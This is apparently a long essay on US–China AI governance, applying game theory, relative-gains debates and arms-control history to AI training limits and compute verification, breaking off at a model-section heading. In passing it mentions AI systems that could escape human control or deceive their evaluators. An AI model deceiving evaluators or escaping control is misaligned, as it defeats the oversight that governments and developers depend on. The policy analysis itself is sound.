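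They lower T because a small lead in AI may not bring military dominance. A rival could steal the leading model or sabotage the project, and if AI began to improve itself very quickly, the winner might lose control of it. If they are right, w in the repeated game is also lower, so retaliation is more likely to deter a breach.

The table also shows that the game becomes one of assurance only at the last step, when C rises from 3 to 5. Making mutual racing worse does not stop a state from racing, because T is still above C. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum justify the increase in C partly by the benefits of working cooperation, which they say would probably need verification and strong enforcement. But working cooperation is what states are trying to achieve. The argument therefore gives states a good reason to look for an agreement, but it is weaker evidence that they would keep one.

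They also don't consider that extinction might be worse than domination by a rival, which could strengthen their case. If R fell below S, their final payoffs would favour restraint whatever the other side did. The same change to the original prisoner's dilemma would instead produce a game of chicken, because a state would still want to race against a rival that held back.

Other writers reach similar conclusions. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, as advocates of racing believe, then racing to build it would risk war and loss of control. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risk to the game could create conditions for cooperation. In Abraham and colleagues' model,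 cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived harms exceed the advantage of being first, but the two countries may still race. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favour acceleration until states can coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks, meaning each side knows the other sees the danger too.

It is hard to say what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, citing open letters, American opinion polls, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks. Their evidence shows that K is probably rising in many people's minds, but the game also depends on W, and a leader who has become more afraid of AI may also have become more impressed by its military value. In September 2026, as Fudenberg and Koh recount, Anthropic's chief executive called for slowing development, and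 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind voiced support. We can't tell from this which game they are in. A player in an assurance game would be willing to slow down if others did, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to make the same offer, because it gains if its rival slows down.

### Standards, warnings and limits on training

Technical standards are mostly a coordination problem. If the United States and China used different formats for incident reports or measured training compute differently, both would waste time and risk misunderstandings. Neither would gain by secretly abandoning a shared format, so the main difficulty is agreeing on whose to use. Standards that require expensive precautions are a different problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing AI models, classifies the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. That is right if every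 developer would prefer to take precautions as long as the others did. If a developer can win customers by skipping the precautions, it is a prisoner's dilemma.

Incident warnings are closest to an assurance game. Both governments do best if both send them, but a government that warns alone reveals a weakness and learns nothing in return. Repetition also helps sustain cooperation, because one unanswered warning rarely does decisive harm and the sender can share less next time. The exception is a government that wants to disguise an attack as an accident, since it gains most when the other side trusts the channel.

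Threats to attack a rival's data centres resemble the game of chicken. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage, with missile strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some promise in this but worry that better security could rule out sabotage and leave missile strikes as the only option. A state might also strike because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system. Governments could reduce that danger by agreeing on which acts would provoke an attack, though this would not stop anyone from training in secret.

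The type of cooperation problem is least certain, and matters most, for limits on training. Such limits are a prisoner's dilemma for a government that thinks it can win the race and that catastrophe is unlikely, but an assurance game for one that fears losing control more than it values winning. Neither government can observe the other's fears or rely on what it says about them, so they would be wise to design the limits for a prisoner's dilemma, with exact definitions of a breach and a way to detect one quickly. Without monitoring, a government that wants to cheat could win the race before the other responds. If both turn out to want restraint, the same monitoring will give them the assurance they need, though they will have to spend money and give up some secrecy.

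## Relative gains and fear of a shift in power

Monitoring can show a government whether its rival is keeping an agreement, but it does little to reassure the government if keeping the agreement would make the rival stronger. Realists, who hold that anarchy makes survival every state's first concern, think a state may refuse a beneficial agreement for this reason alone. Joseph Grieco made this case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), arguing that Keohane's school misunderstands how anarchy discourages states from cooperating.

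### Profitable deals that a state refuses

Grieco called states "defensive positionalists". Lieshout (1992) explains in *Neo-institutional realism* that this means a state cares more about stopping others from gaining on it than about its own profit, because its security depends on its relative capabilities.

Grieco put the idea into a formula, U = V − k(W − V). V is the state's gain from a deal, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds its partner gaining more. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Suppose V is 3 and W is 5. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 2, and the state accepts. If k is 2, the deal is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, and the state refuses, although it would have gained 3 by signing. The state is indifferent when k is 1.5.

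A partner with the same k of 2 values this deal at 9, because the gap is in its favour. It could bring the first state to break-even by handing over 0.2 of its 5, since a transfer both raises V and lowers W. So unequal gains should block a deal mainly when the side that gains more cannot transfer part of its gain. Governments can transfer money fairly easily, but a military lead is much harder to share.

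Concern about gaps in payoffs also makes cheating harder to deter, even when compliance would benefit both sides equally. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the previous section, the payoffs were T = 4, C = 3, R = 2 and S = 1. Grieco's formula leaves C and R unchanged because both states receive the same amount in each case. But a cheater now also values the gap of 3 between itself and its victim, so a state must be more patient to resist the temptation to cheat. The table assumes that the victim discovers a breach after one round.

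| k | T | S | Lowest d at which a state complies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 7 | −2 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 10 | −5 | 0.88 |

One of two faults Lieshout found in Grieco's argument is that it neglects what a state can expect if it refuses an agreement. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will ally with another state even if that state gains far more from the alliance. In the first example, if both states would lose 2 without an agreement, refusing is worth −2, so even the state with a k of 2 should sign.

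The other fault is that the formula predicts fewer refusals than Grieco's verbal argument. If a state gains 25 and its partner 60, the verbal argument predicts that the state will refuse. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, and the state accepts. Lieshout counted this against the formula. It seems a better reason to drop the verbal version, since states do sign unequal deals, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the superpowers kept their arsenals.

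### How many states there are, and what a gain can buy

If the formula is right, how much relative gains matter depends on k and on whose gains a state compares with its own. Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains are unlikely to matter much when the absolute gains are large or when more than two states are involved. Keohane and Martin relied on this result in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995).

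To see why the number of states matters, suppose that the state with a k of 2 compares its gain with the average gain of all the others. With only one other state, the deal is worth −1, as before. Now add a third state that stays outside and gains nothing. The average gain of the other two falls to 2.5, which is less than the first state's 3, so the deal is worth 3 − 2 × (2.5 − 3) = 4. With ten states, eight of them outside the deal, it is worth about 7.9. The value rises because both cooperating states gain more than those outside, even if they gain unequally.

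Adding states to an agreement reduces concern about relative gains only if each state worries about all the others equally. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), an exchange with Powell and Snidal, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. The objection is fair where two states mainly fear each other. Adding Switzerland to an agreement between the United States and China would not change how either felt about the other's gain.

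Robert Powell's 1991 model explains where the concern comes from. In the model, states care only about their own payoffs, but a rival may be able to use its larger gain to attack them. In the same deal, suppose the rival's extra 2 would raise its chance of winning a war by 5 percentage points, with 100 at stake. If the rival is sure to fight, the gap reduces the state's expected payoff by 5 and the deal is worth −2, which is what Grieco's formula gives when k is 2.5. If the rival would lose too much by fighting to consider war, the gap does no harm and k is 0.

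*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a scholar's blog post, explains Powell's reasoning by comparing states to firms. Economists assume that a firm wants profit whether it is a monopolist or one of many competitors, and they explain differences in firms' behaviour by the markets they are in. Powell likewise argued in 1994 that a state's security environment causes its concern for relative gains, so theorists should explain that concern rather than assume it. Grieco thought Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important sources of the concern. Powell's version is still more useful, because an analyst can ask what a particular gain would let a rival do.

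### Whether institutions can ease the fear

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, John Mearsheimer (1994) extended the realist criticism to institutions in general, arguing that they have "minimal influence on state behavior" and that states must care primarily about relative gains when they consider cooperating. Keohane and Martin replied that he had also allowed for exceptions when the threat of aggressive war is low, as when both sides have nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. Allowing these exceptions brings his position close to Powell's.

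Keohane and Martin also noted that Mearsheimer had expected in 1990 that NATO would break up without a Soviet threat and the European Community would weaken, but by 1995 both were expanding. Governments were also investing money and reputation in them, which would be strange if institutions made no difference. This is good evidence against Mearsheimer's broadest claim. But it comes from allies, who have the least reason to fear one another's gains, and Keohane and Martin thought it obvious that institutions would not matter in a world of only two states with completely opposed interests.

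They argued that institutions can help states divide the gains by singling out one of several possible bargains. An institution can also reassure members that gains will even out over time, for example by disclosing what each member of an alliance spends on its forces.

Disclosure works if governments have overestimated the gap between their gains. A state with a k of 2 that stands to gain 3, but fears its partner will gain 5, will sign once it learns that its partner will also gain 3. If it had expected equal gains and learns that its partner will gain 5, it will refuse. An institution that only informs its members therefore cannot save a deal whose real terms one member would reject.

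### Promises about future strength

A state may also fear a rival's growth that no agreement has caused. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) analyses a declining state that faces a rising one. The rising state would like to promise not to exploit its later strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) explains, both know that the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. This problem can arise even if neither side lies or hides anything, so better monitoring would not solve it.

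Suppose A is declining and B is rising, and they divide something worth 1 a year. Either can fight to take all of it for good, but a war would destroy 20 per cent of its value. B would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 60 per cent chance from next year on. If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year. If it waits, B will accept no less than the 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 a year it could expect from fighting, which leaves A with at most 0.52.

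Both would be better off if A received 0.6 a year permanently and B received 0.4, since B could expect only 0.24 from a war this year. But A knows that B would no longer accept 0.4 next year. The most B can credibly offer is this year's entire value, followed by 0.52 a year. A declining state that is patient enough will therefore attack if the shift in the chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the value that survives a war, exceeds the share that the war destroys. Here the shift is 0.3 and the surviving share is 0.8, so the product is 0.24, which exceeds the 0.2 destroyed.

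A slower shift gives B more time to compensate A. The table shows A's discounted average yearly value if d is 0.95 and B lets A have everything until the shift is complete.

| A's choice | Average yearly value |
| --- | --- |
| Fight now | 0.560 |
| Wait, if the shift takes one year | 0.544 |
| Wait, if the shift takes two years | 0.567 |

The problem can also arise when states bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A concession today makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon found that states can still avoid war if each concession shifts power only slightly. Powell showed that bargaining can break down if a concession shifts power sharply, for instance by giving one side control of a mountain pass.

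Keohane expected better information to help states cooperate, but Powell's account of 1939 shows that it doesn't always do so. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more certain of what he wanted, and they were unwilling to concede it. Some uncertainty remained when the war began, but in Powell's account it was not the main cause of the war.

### Why security is harder than trade

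Rivalry and the danger of irreversible mistakes make regimes harder to build in security than in trade, but Jervis thought security regimes were possible. His example of success, the Concert of Europe, worked because the great powers took a broader and longer view of their interests than usual. He set out four conditions for a security regime. The great powers must prefer a regulated world to one in which each looks after itself, and each must believe that the others share this preference. None can think that expansion is the best way to be safe, and all must see war and the unrestrained pursuit of security as damaging. In his view, the superpowers of 1982 had no such regime, because the rules between them mostly reflected their power and interests at the time.

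The Concert of Europe may be hard to repeat. In *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, Humphreys quotes Jervis's later view that concerts arise "after, and only after, a major war fought to contain a potential hegemon". Humphreys notes that this seems to rule out building one to prevent a war. The political scientist Dan Lindley points out that scholars disagree about how much the Concert achieved.

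Keohane and Martin rejected any clean division between security and economics. If Powell is right about convertible gains, they had good reason, because some trade raises the same fears as an arms agreement. For example, a buyer of advanced chips may use them to build weapons.

### What a freeze would mean for the United States and China

Snidal's point that relative gains matter less when many states are involved offers little reassurance for AI, because the two leading states are each other's main rivals. Their gains may also be military. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) compares the danger of an AI race with that of the nuclear arms race, in which relative advantages brought large benefits. By Powell's reasoning, k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, should stay fairly low while both countries can retaliate with nuclear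 weapons, but it would rise sharply if either government thought that AI could find or disable those weapons.

A freeze on AI development would keep the trailing state behind. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* discusses a comparable case, the 1993 border agreement in which China and India reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after the fighting of 1962. Goodwill followed, but India had accepted less territory than it wanted. A freeze on AI would similarly give the United States and China some safety while confirming the American lead.

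Chinese reactions in 2026 fit this concern. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing development and for measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China. On 14 September a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry about the calls for a slowdown and Amodei's warning of a Chinese lead. According to The Indian Express, the spokesman said that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and took no position on slowing down. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that Beijing has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Its objections probably do not come from dismissing the risks, since official Chinese guidance now warns of models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators.

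On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by extracting their outputs, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. Although the agencies were not objecting to a slowdown, a government that believes its rival is taking its technology will be reluctant to give up any of its lead. Amodei expressed the American fear more directly in his essay, warning that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the US and the world".

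Each government's view of a freeze depends on what it expects from racing. A Chinese government that expects to catch up would lose from a freeze, while one that expects to fall further behind might welcome it as a way to keep the gap from growing. Chip forecasts give some support to both expectations.

Suppose the leader's capability is 100 and the laggard's is 80. If they race, the leader expects to keep its lead of 20, while the laggard expects to catch up. An agreement would cap the leader at 100 and give each side a safety benefit worth 15. Each side subtracts from that benefit k times the amount by which its relative position under the agreement falls short of what it expected from racing. The table uses k = 1.

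| Limit on the laggard | Value to the leader | Value to the laggard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 (a freeze) | 15 | −5 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 (equality) | −5 | 15 |

Each rejects one of the extremes, but both would accept a limit that let the laggard close half the gap. If k were above 1.5, no limit would satisfy them both. Governments could reduce k by making a lead less useful for attack. For instance, they might agree to keep AI out of their nuclear command systems and not to use it against each other's systems. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, mentions nuclear command as a possible later subject for the dialogue, though neither government has adopted the idea. A larger safety benefit or sharing the economic gains from AI would also help.

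None of this would let a government credibly promise how it will behave once it is much stronger. Limits on training could still ease that problem by slowing the shift in power and leaving more time for compensation. The danger would return when the limits ended, because a country with a large stock of idle chips could then pull ahead within months. Its rival might prefer to act before they expired. Loosening the limits gradually would be safer than ending them all on the same day.

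## Monitoring: enough to show compliance, not so much as to endanger security

Even when two rivals can find a limit that suits them both, each has to be able to check that the other is keeping it. Military rivals seldom reach such agreements. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since the first in 1713, which makes them only somewhat more common than wars between states. The count is broad enough to include the Treaty of Versailles, whose terms the victors imposed on Germany.

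Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find it puzzling that rivals so seldom agree to limit their arms. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of its output. Rivals could in principle agree at once on whatever settlement an arms race would lead to, and save the money they would have spent on the race. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete, because a government can prove its compliance by allowing inspections. But inspectors who come to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack it.

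### When a deal is possible

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A watches state B, which could arm in secret. B can open itself to monitoring or stay closed, which leaves A with only its own spies and satellites. If A finds B arming, it can respond with war, sanctions or new weapons. Where A's own intelligence isn't good enough, a deal requires monitoring that catches cheating often enough that B prefers to comply. The monitoring must also reveal so little else that A would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned against B.

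Let q be the chance that monitoring catches an unfinished attempt to arm in a given year. Let L be the lowest q that deters B from cheating, and let H be the highest q that is still safe for B. A deal is possible only if L ≤ H.

Suppose everything the two states dispute is worth 100. Without a deal they would fight, which would leave A with 55 and B with 25 and destroy the other 20. A therefore needs at least 55 from a deal, so B can get up to 45. If B cheats by arming in secret, it loses 0.5 for each year of work and has a 20 per cent chance of success each year. It can expect 75 if it arms first, 25 if A catches it before then, and 45 if neither happens. Both states value next year at 95 per cent of this one. With these numbers, cheating stops being worthwhile once q, A's yearly chance of catching work that has not yet succeeded, reaches 34 per cent.

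So far the inspectors have learned nothing else. Now suppose full monitoring would shift some of the value of a conflict from B to A, and partial monitoring would shift a proportionate share. A then demands more from the deal, which leaves B with less and makes arming more tempting, so L rises. B would rather expel the inspectors and arm openly than accept less than about 34.5, so A can get at most 65.5. If monitoring raises what A expects from a conflict above that, no division of the 100 satisfies both.

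| Value that full monitoring shifts to A | L (deters B) | H (safe for B) | Is a deal possible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 34% | 100% | Yes |
| 10 | 39% | 100% | Yes |
| 20 | 46% | 53% | Barely |
| 30 | 55% | 35% | No |

A has to watch B more closely if B could arm faster. With a 30 per cent yearly chance of success instead of 20, L would be 61 per cent even if the inspectors learned nothing else.

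In the model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, however decisive the weapon. With good enough monitoring, A would learn of a breach immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This matters for AI, where a secret breach might win the race outright. But the argument assumes that the deal does not slow A's response. Although Coe and Vaynman show that their main results hold when both states can arm, a state that had halted its own training might need months to restart, and would then be worse off than if it had never agreed.

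### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States could not confirm this from outside. Iraq had concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect. Thorough inspections would have had to cover Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which hid weapons work but also protected Saddam personally. The United States was trying to organise his overthrow at the time, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Iraq mostly obstructed visits to such sites. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

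Other scholars have argued that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had given up its weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that an American-led survey group did so after the invasion, but that group worked in an occupied country. The case also suggests that the danger of inspections depends on the aims of the state that learns from them. Palace inspections would have threatened Saddam much less if the United States had been content to leave him in power.

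Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties signed at Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 did not provide for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns. Air forces and armies were harder to limit because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly.

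Inspection could have solved this. Allied officers had supervised German disarmament under the Versailles treaty, and even the French admitted that it had worked. But Britain would not accept the same treatment. Its stocks of war material had run low, and inspectors would have discovered what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it. A government may therefore refuse inspection because it is weak, even if it does not intend to cheat.

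The superpowers faced the same difficulty during the Cold War. The CIA noted in a 1951 report that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviet Union to conceal weapons but would reveal more American secrets. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but in 1972 they limited missiles in SALT I without any inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, attribute it to Soviet missiles becoming easier to distinguish from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched both from similar pads, often with the same boosters. Later it moved the missiles into underground silos, and American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The explanations are compatible, since satellites are most useful when the things they photograph look different.

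The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 did need inspectors, because its missiles sat on mobile launchers that satellites could miss. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but realised that it could not safely accept them itself. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Everyone understood that some violations could escape notice, but the negotiators accepted this lower q, in the terms of the example, in return for a much smaller leak. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections after deciding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence.

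These three contests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. The trade-off explains less of the world's arming than that, because much of the spending in these contests had other causes, including the rivals' desire to win. But the cases are good evidence that the trade-off operates in very different settings, and the INF Treaty shows that careful design can ease it.

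### Whether hostile states can agree at all

Vaynman argues that political upheaval makes arms control more likely. Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival would cheat, so it signs nothing. Then the rival gets a new leader, or unrest breaks out there, and the government's estimate falls to 55 per cent. It still expects cheating, but the possible gain now justifies an agreement with intrusive monitoring. Vaynman calls this "risking". In the other route, "hedging", two governments that trusted each other enough to rely on an informal understanding become less sure of each other, so they write it down and begin to exchange some information.

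The INF Treaty looks like a case of risk-taking. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers were debating whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's political troubles at home. This argument about uncertainty fits Keohane's view that doubt makes governments want information, with the addition that a government already certain of its rival's bad faith won't seek it. But the argument is hard to test on this case because Gorbachev turned out to be a reformer. The treaty may owe less to uncertainty than to a real change for the better, though nobody could be sure of it at the time.

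Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that the United States would probably be safer without arms control treaties of the kind it has signed so far. In Dodge's account of the past century, democracies keep their promises while authoritarian rivals break theirs when it suits them. Germany violated the Versailles treaty from the start, Japan exceeded its naval tonnage, and Russia violated New START before it expired. Dodge adds that elected leaders who campaigned for a treaty are slow to admit it is failing, and quotes the strategist Colin Gray, who held that the hostility that creates the need for arms control is "the very reason why arms control must fail".

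Gray's claim is too strong. The United States and the Soviet Union were still adversaries when they agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, although their relations were improving. We also can't tell from a list of violations how much the parties would have armed without a treaty. Coe and Vaynman credit the naval treaties with holding down spending on large warships for more than a decade.

But Dodge points out that detection does not deter a government that expects no response. In Coe and Vaynman's model, A responds whenever it catches B, but Germany and Japan suffered very little for their breaches. Dodge proposes that Congress demand a list of the most likely violations and a concrete consequence for each, so that officials would spend less time debating whether a breach had occurred. That would make sense for AI too, because the first signs of a breach are likely to be ambiguous.

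### Technology with both civilian and military uses

Almost every military technology has civilian counterparts, so having them can't by itself explain why states limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and found two features that help explain it. One is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a deal needs. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much an inspector would see beyond what the deal covers.

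| | Few, separate uses | Many uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: limits with no inspectors or restricted ones |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: limits with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970: no effective limits |

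Nuclear plants were suitable for inspection because they were separate from other facilities. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal nuclear technology for the Soviet Union, but not that they would learn about the rest of the country's defences.

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand cell a "dead zone". Anti-satellite weapons fall in this cell, and talks on banning them failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was harmless but struggled to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration had concluded that inspections close enough to settle such questions would reveal too much. The one agreement in this cell, the Biological Weapons Convention, has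 serious verification problems.

They expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well, because the difference between a military system and a civilian one may lie deep in the code, and because AI will be everywhere. They suggest that governments regulate conduct instead of capabilities. A duty to report incidents is one such rule. They acknowledge that governments could then respond only after the damage is done, which would be too late if a system had permanently escaped human control.

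Their forecast seems right for rules about military uses of AI, but less so for limits on training. AI was not among their 24 technologies, so this is an extrapolation. An inspector enforcing a cap on training would only need to know how much compute had gone into a model, not what the model was for. Chips and large data centres are physical objects, like nuclear plants and unlike software. But data centres are much less isolated than nuclear plants, since the same building may serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency.

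### What inspectors could see in AI, and what they might expose

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that a state has described its declared uses of compute accurately, and checking that it has no undeclared ones. The paper describes six largely independent sources of evidence. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do. Outside the chips, some devices could record the data that chips exchange, and sensors could measure physical signs such as power use. The other three sources are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

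With training records, inspectors could rerun part of a declared job to check whether it gives the declared result. They would then add up the computing time that the records account for. If too little computing time is left over for a forbidden training run, the state has shown its compliance without anyone having to search for one.

Collecting most of this evidence could expose secrets. The most valuable are a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who copied them could run the model without having paid to train it. Training data and code could also help a competitor, and a data centre may run military jobs on the same machines. Even a count of chips could be sensitive. China might be in Britain's position of 1932 if an accurate count showed Washington how well its export controls were working. American officials would then be wrong to assume that China was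 refusing inspection to hide a violation.

Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be less dangerous in an open society, where outsiders already know a lot and civilian firms own the sites. By that reasoning, the United States has fewer state secrets at risk in its commercial data centres than China does, though its companies may have more technology to lose. A neutral monitor could help by reporting only whether each side complied, but each government would have to believe the other had not infiltrated it, as the CIA reportedly infiltrated the weapons inspections in Iraq.

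Technical measures might show compliance with an AI agreement without endangering security, as the factory sensor did for the INF Treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favour restricting how much data can pass in and out of a group of chips. The chips could still be used to answer users' questions but could not be used efficiently in a large training run, and inspectors would not have to read any code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way for parties that do not trust each other's processors to record everything that enters and leaves a group of AI machines.

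Trust in the equipment is a serious problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that commercial security chips would satisfy rival governments, because manufacturers design them quickly and for lesser threats. A government may also suspect that a device has a hidden flaw that gives the other side access. The two sides could design a device together, or each could supply its own processor and have the device lock whenever the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors could also take finished devices apart. If 1,000 devices had been doctored, testing one in every thousand of all devices at random would give inspectors a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one doctored device. Testing three in every thousand would raise that to 95 per cent.

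### Which AI rules governments could check now

The surveys from 2024 to 2026 broadly agree on which monitoring methods are ready. The table assumes that each state lets inspectors into its declared sites.

| Rule | Main evidence | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared chips stay where they are | Chip counts, cameras | Ready |
| A declared site stays switched off | Power supply, cameras | Ready |
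| New chips go only to declared sites | Factory and shipping records | Largely ready, if the main producers cooperate |
| No very large hidden sites | Satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers | Fairly good, but not certain |
| No large training runs at a working site | Training records, reruns, sensors | Needs years of development or very deep access |
| A model has passed agreed tests | Secure testing of the actual model | Early versions only, and the tests are immature |
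| No small hidden sites | Intelligence, whistleblowers | Poor |
| No forbidden research | Staff, code reviews | Poor |

Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while most of the other methods they examined need years of work. Ansari (2026) rates 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and similarly concludes that physical inspection is usable now, but that the tools a treaty would need most are the least mature. Meters built into chips, for example, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. If governments started today, they might have these meters in place in five and a half to eight years, by which time more countries may be able to make advanced chips outside the system.

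Software that tries to recognise training from outside is more developed, but not reliable enough to use alone. Ansari reports that one such program identified AI training correctly 95 per cent of the time when nobody was trying to deceive it. If a program that accurate screened 1,000 jobs, one of them forbidden, it would probably flag the forbidden job along with about 50 innocent ones. Inspectors would have to look more closely at each flagged job, which could expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman note that false alarms also make a deal harder to sustain, because a state may be punished even if it complies.

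Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider hidden sites the weakest point of monitoring. New chips are fairly easy to track because very few companies can make them or their key parts, but existing chips are harder. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but the facilities it has located hold only 15 per cent of the total. A determined search would find many more facilities. Satellites can spot the largest data centres by their cooling equipment, but small ones look like ordinary buildings. As algorithms improve, developers will need fewer chips to build a dangerous system, so a limit that governments can check today may become impossible to check later unless they have registered the chips by then.

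Governments could practise monitoring before they agree on any limits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test methods such as video tours of data centres in which the auditor directs the camera. If the United States sold China chips in return for inspections, both countries would learn how much an inspection reveals while the stakes were still fairly low.

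A ban on dangerous research would be the hardest of these rules to verify. Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt may need one, because better algorithms could otherwise offset a limit on compute. Scher lists 28 possible methods, from search warrants to reviews of training code, and says that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Research that needs few chips leaves little for satellites or power meters to detect, and reviewing a laboratory's code would expose what it most wants to protect. Such a ban would fall in Vaynman and Volpe's dead zone even if limits on large training runs did not.

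A complete shutdown of large data centres would be much easier to verify than a limit on their use, because inspectors could confirm that the power was off without looking at any code. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to distinguish civilian ones from military ones. No government would have accepted the damage to its economy. Governments would object to a data centre shutdown for the same reason, because businesses now depend on data centres. Those that want to keep using AI while limiting its development will therefore probably have to allow inspectors closer to their secrets.

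## A formal model of a two-power pause on AI development

How closely inspectors need to watch depends partly on how long a government would have to respond to a breach, and that time can change during an agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how it would change if two leading powers paused AI development. The main result is that a pause can stop being worth keeping even if both sides comply and neither gains on the other, because each has less time to catch the other cheating as their stocks of chips grow.

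### Plan A

Gan wrote the model to test Plan A, a proposal published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *AI 2040* calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040.

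Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains how the two countries would monitor each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side could audit. The AI Futures Project expects this to account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and estimates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. It doesn't want the arrangement to last many decades, because arms control agreements tend to lapse and dangerous systems will need fewer chips as the technology improves.

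Plan A slows AI mainly by restricting new algorithms, while the stock of chips keeps growing. One reason for this approach is that a larger model with human-readable reasoning may be safer than a smaller, cleverer one without it. But a government that broke the agreement could use the extra chips.

### How the payoffs are built

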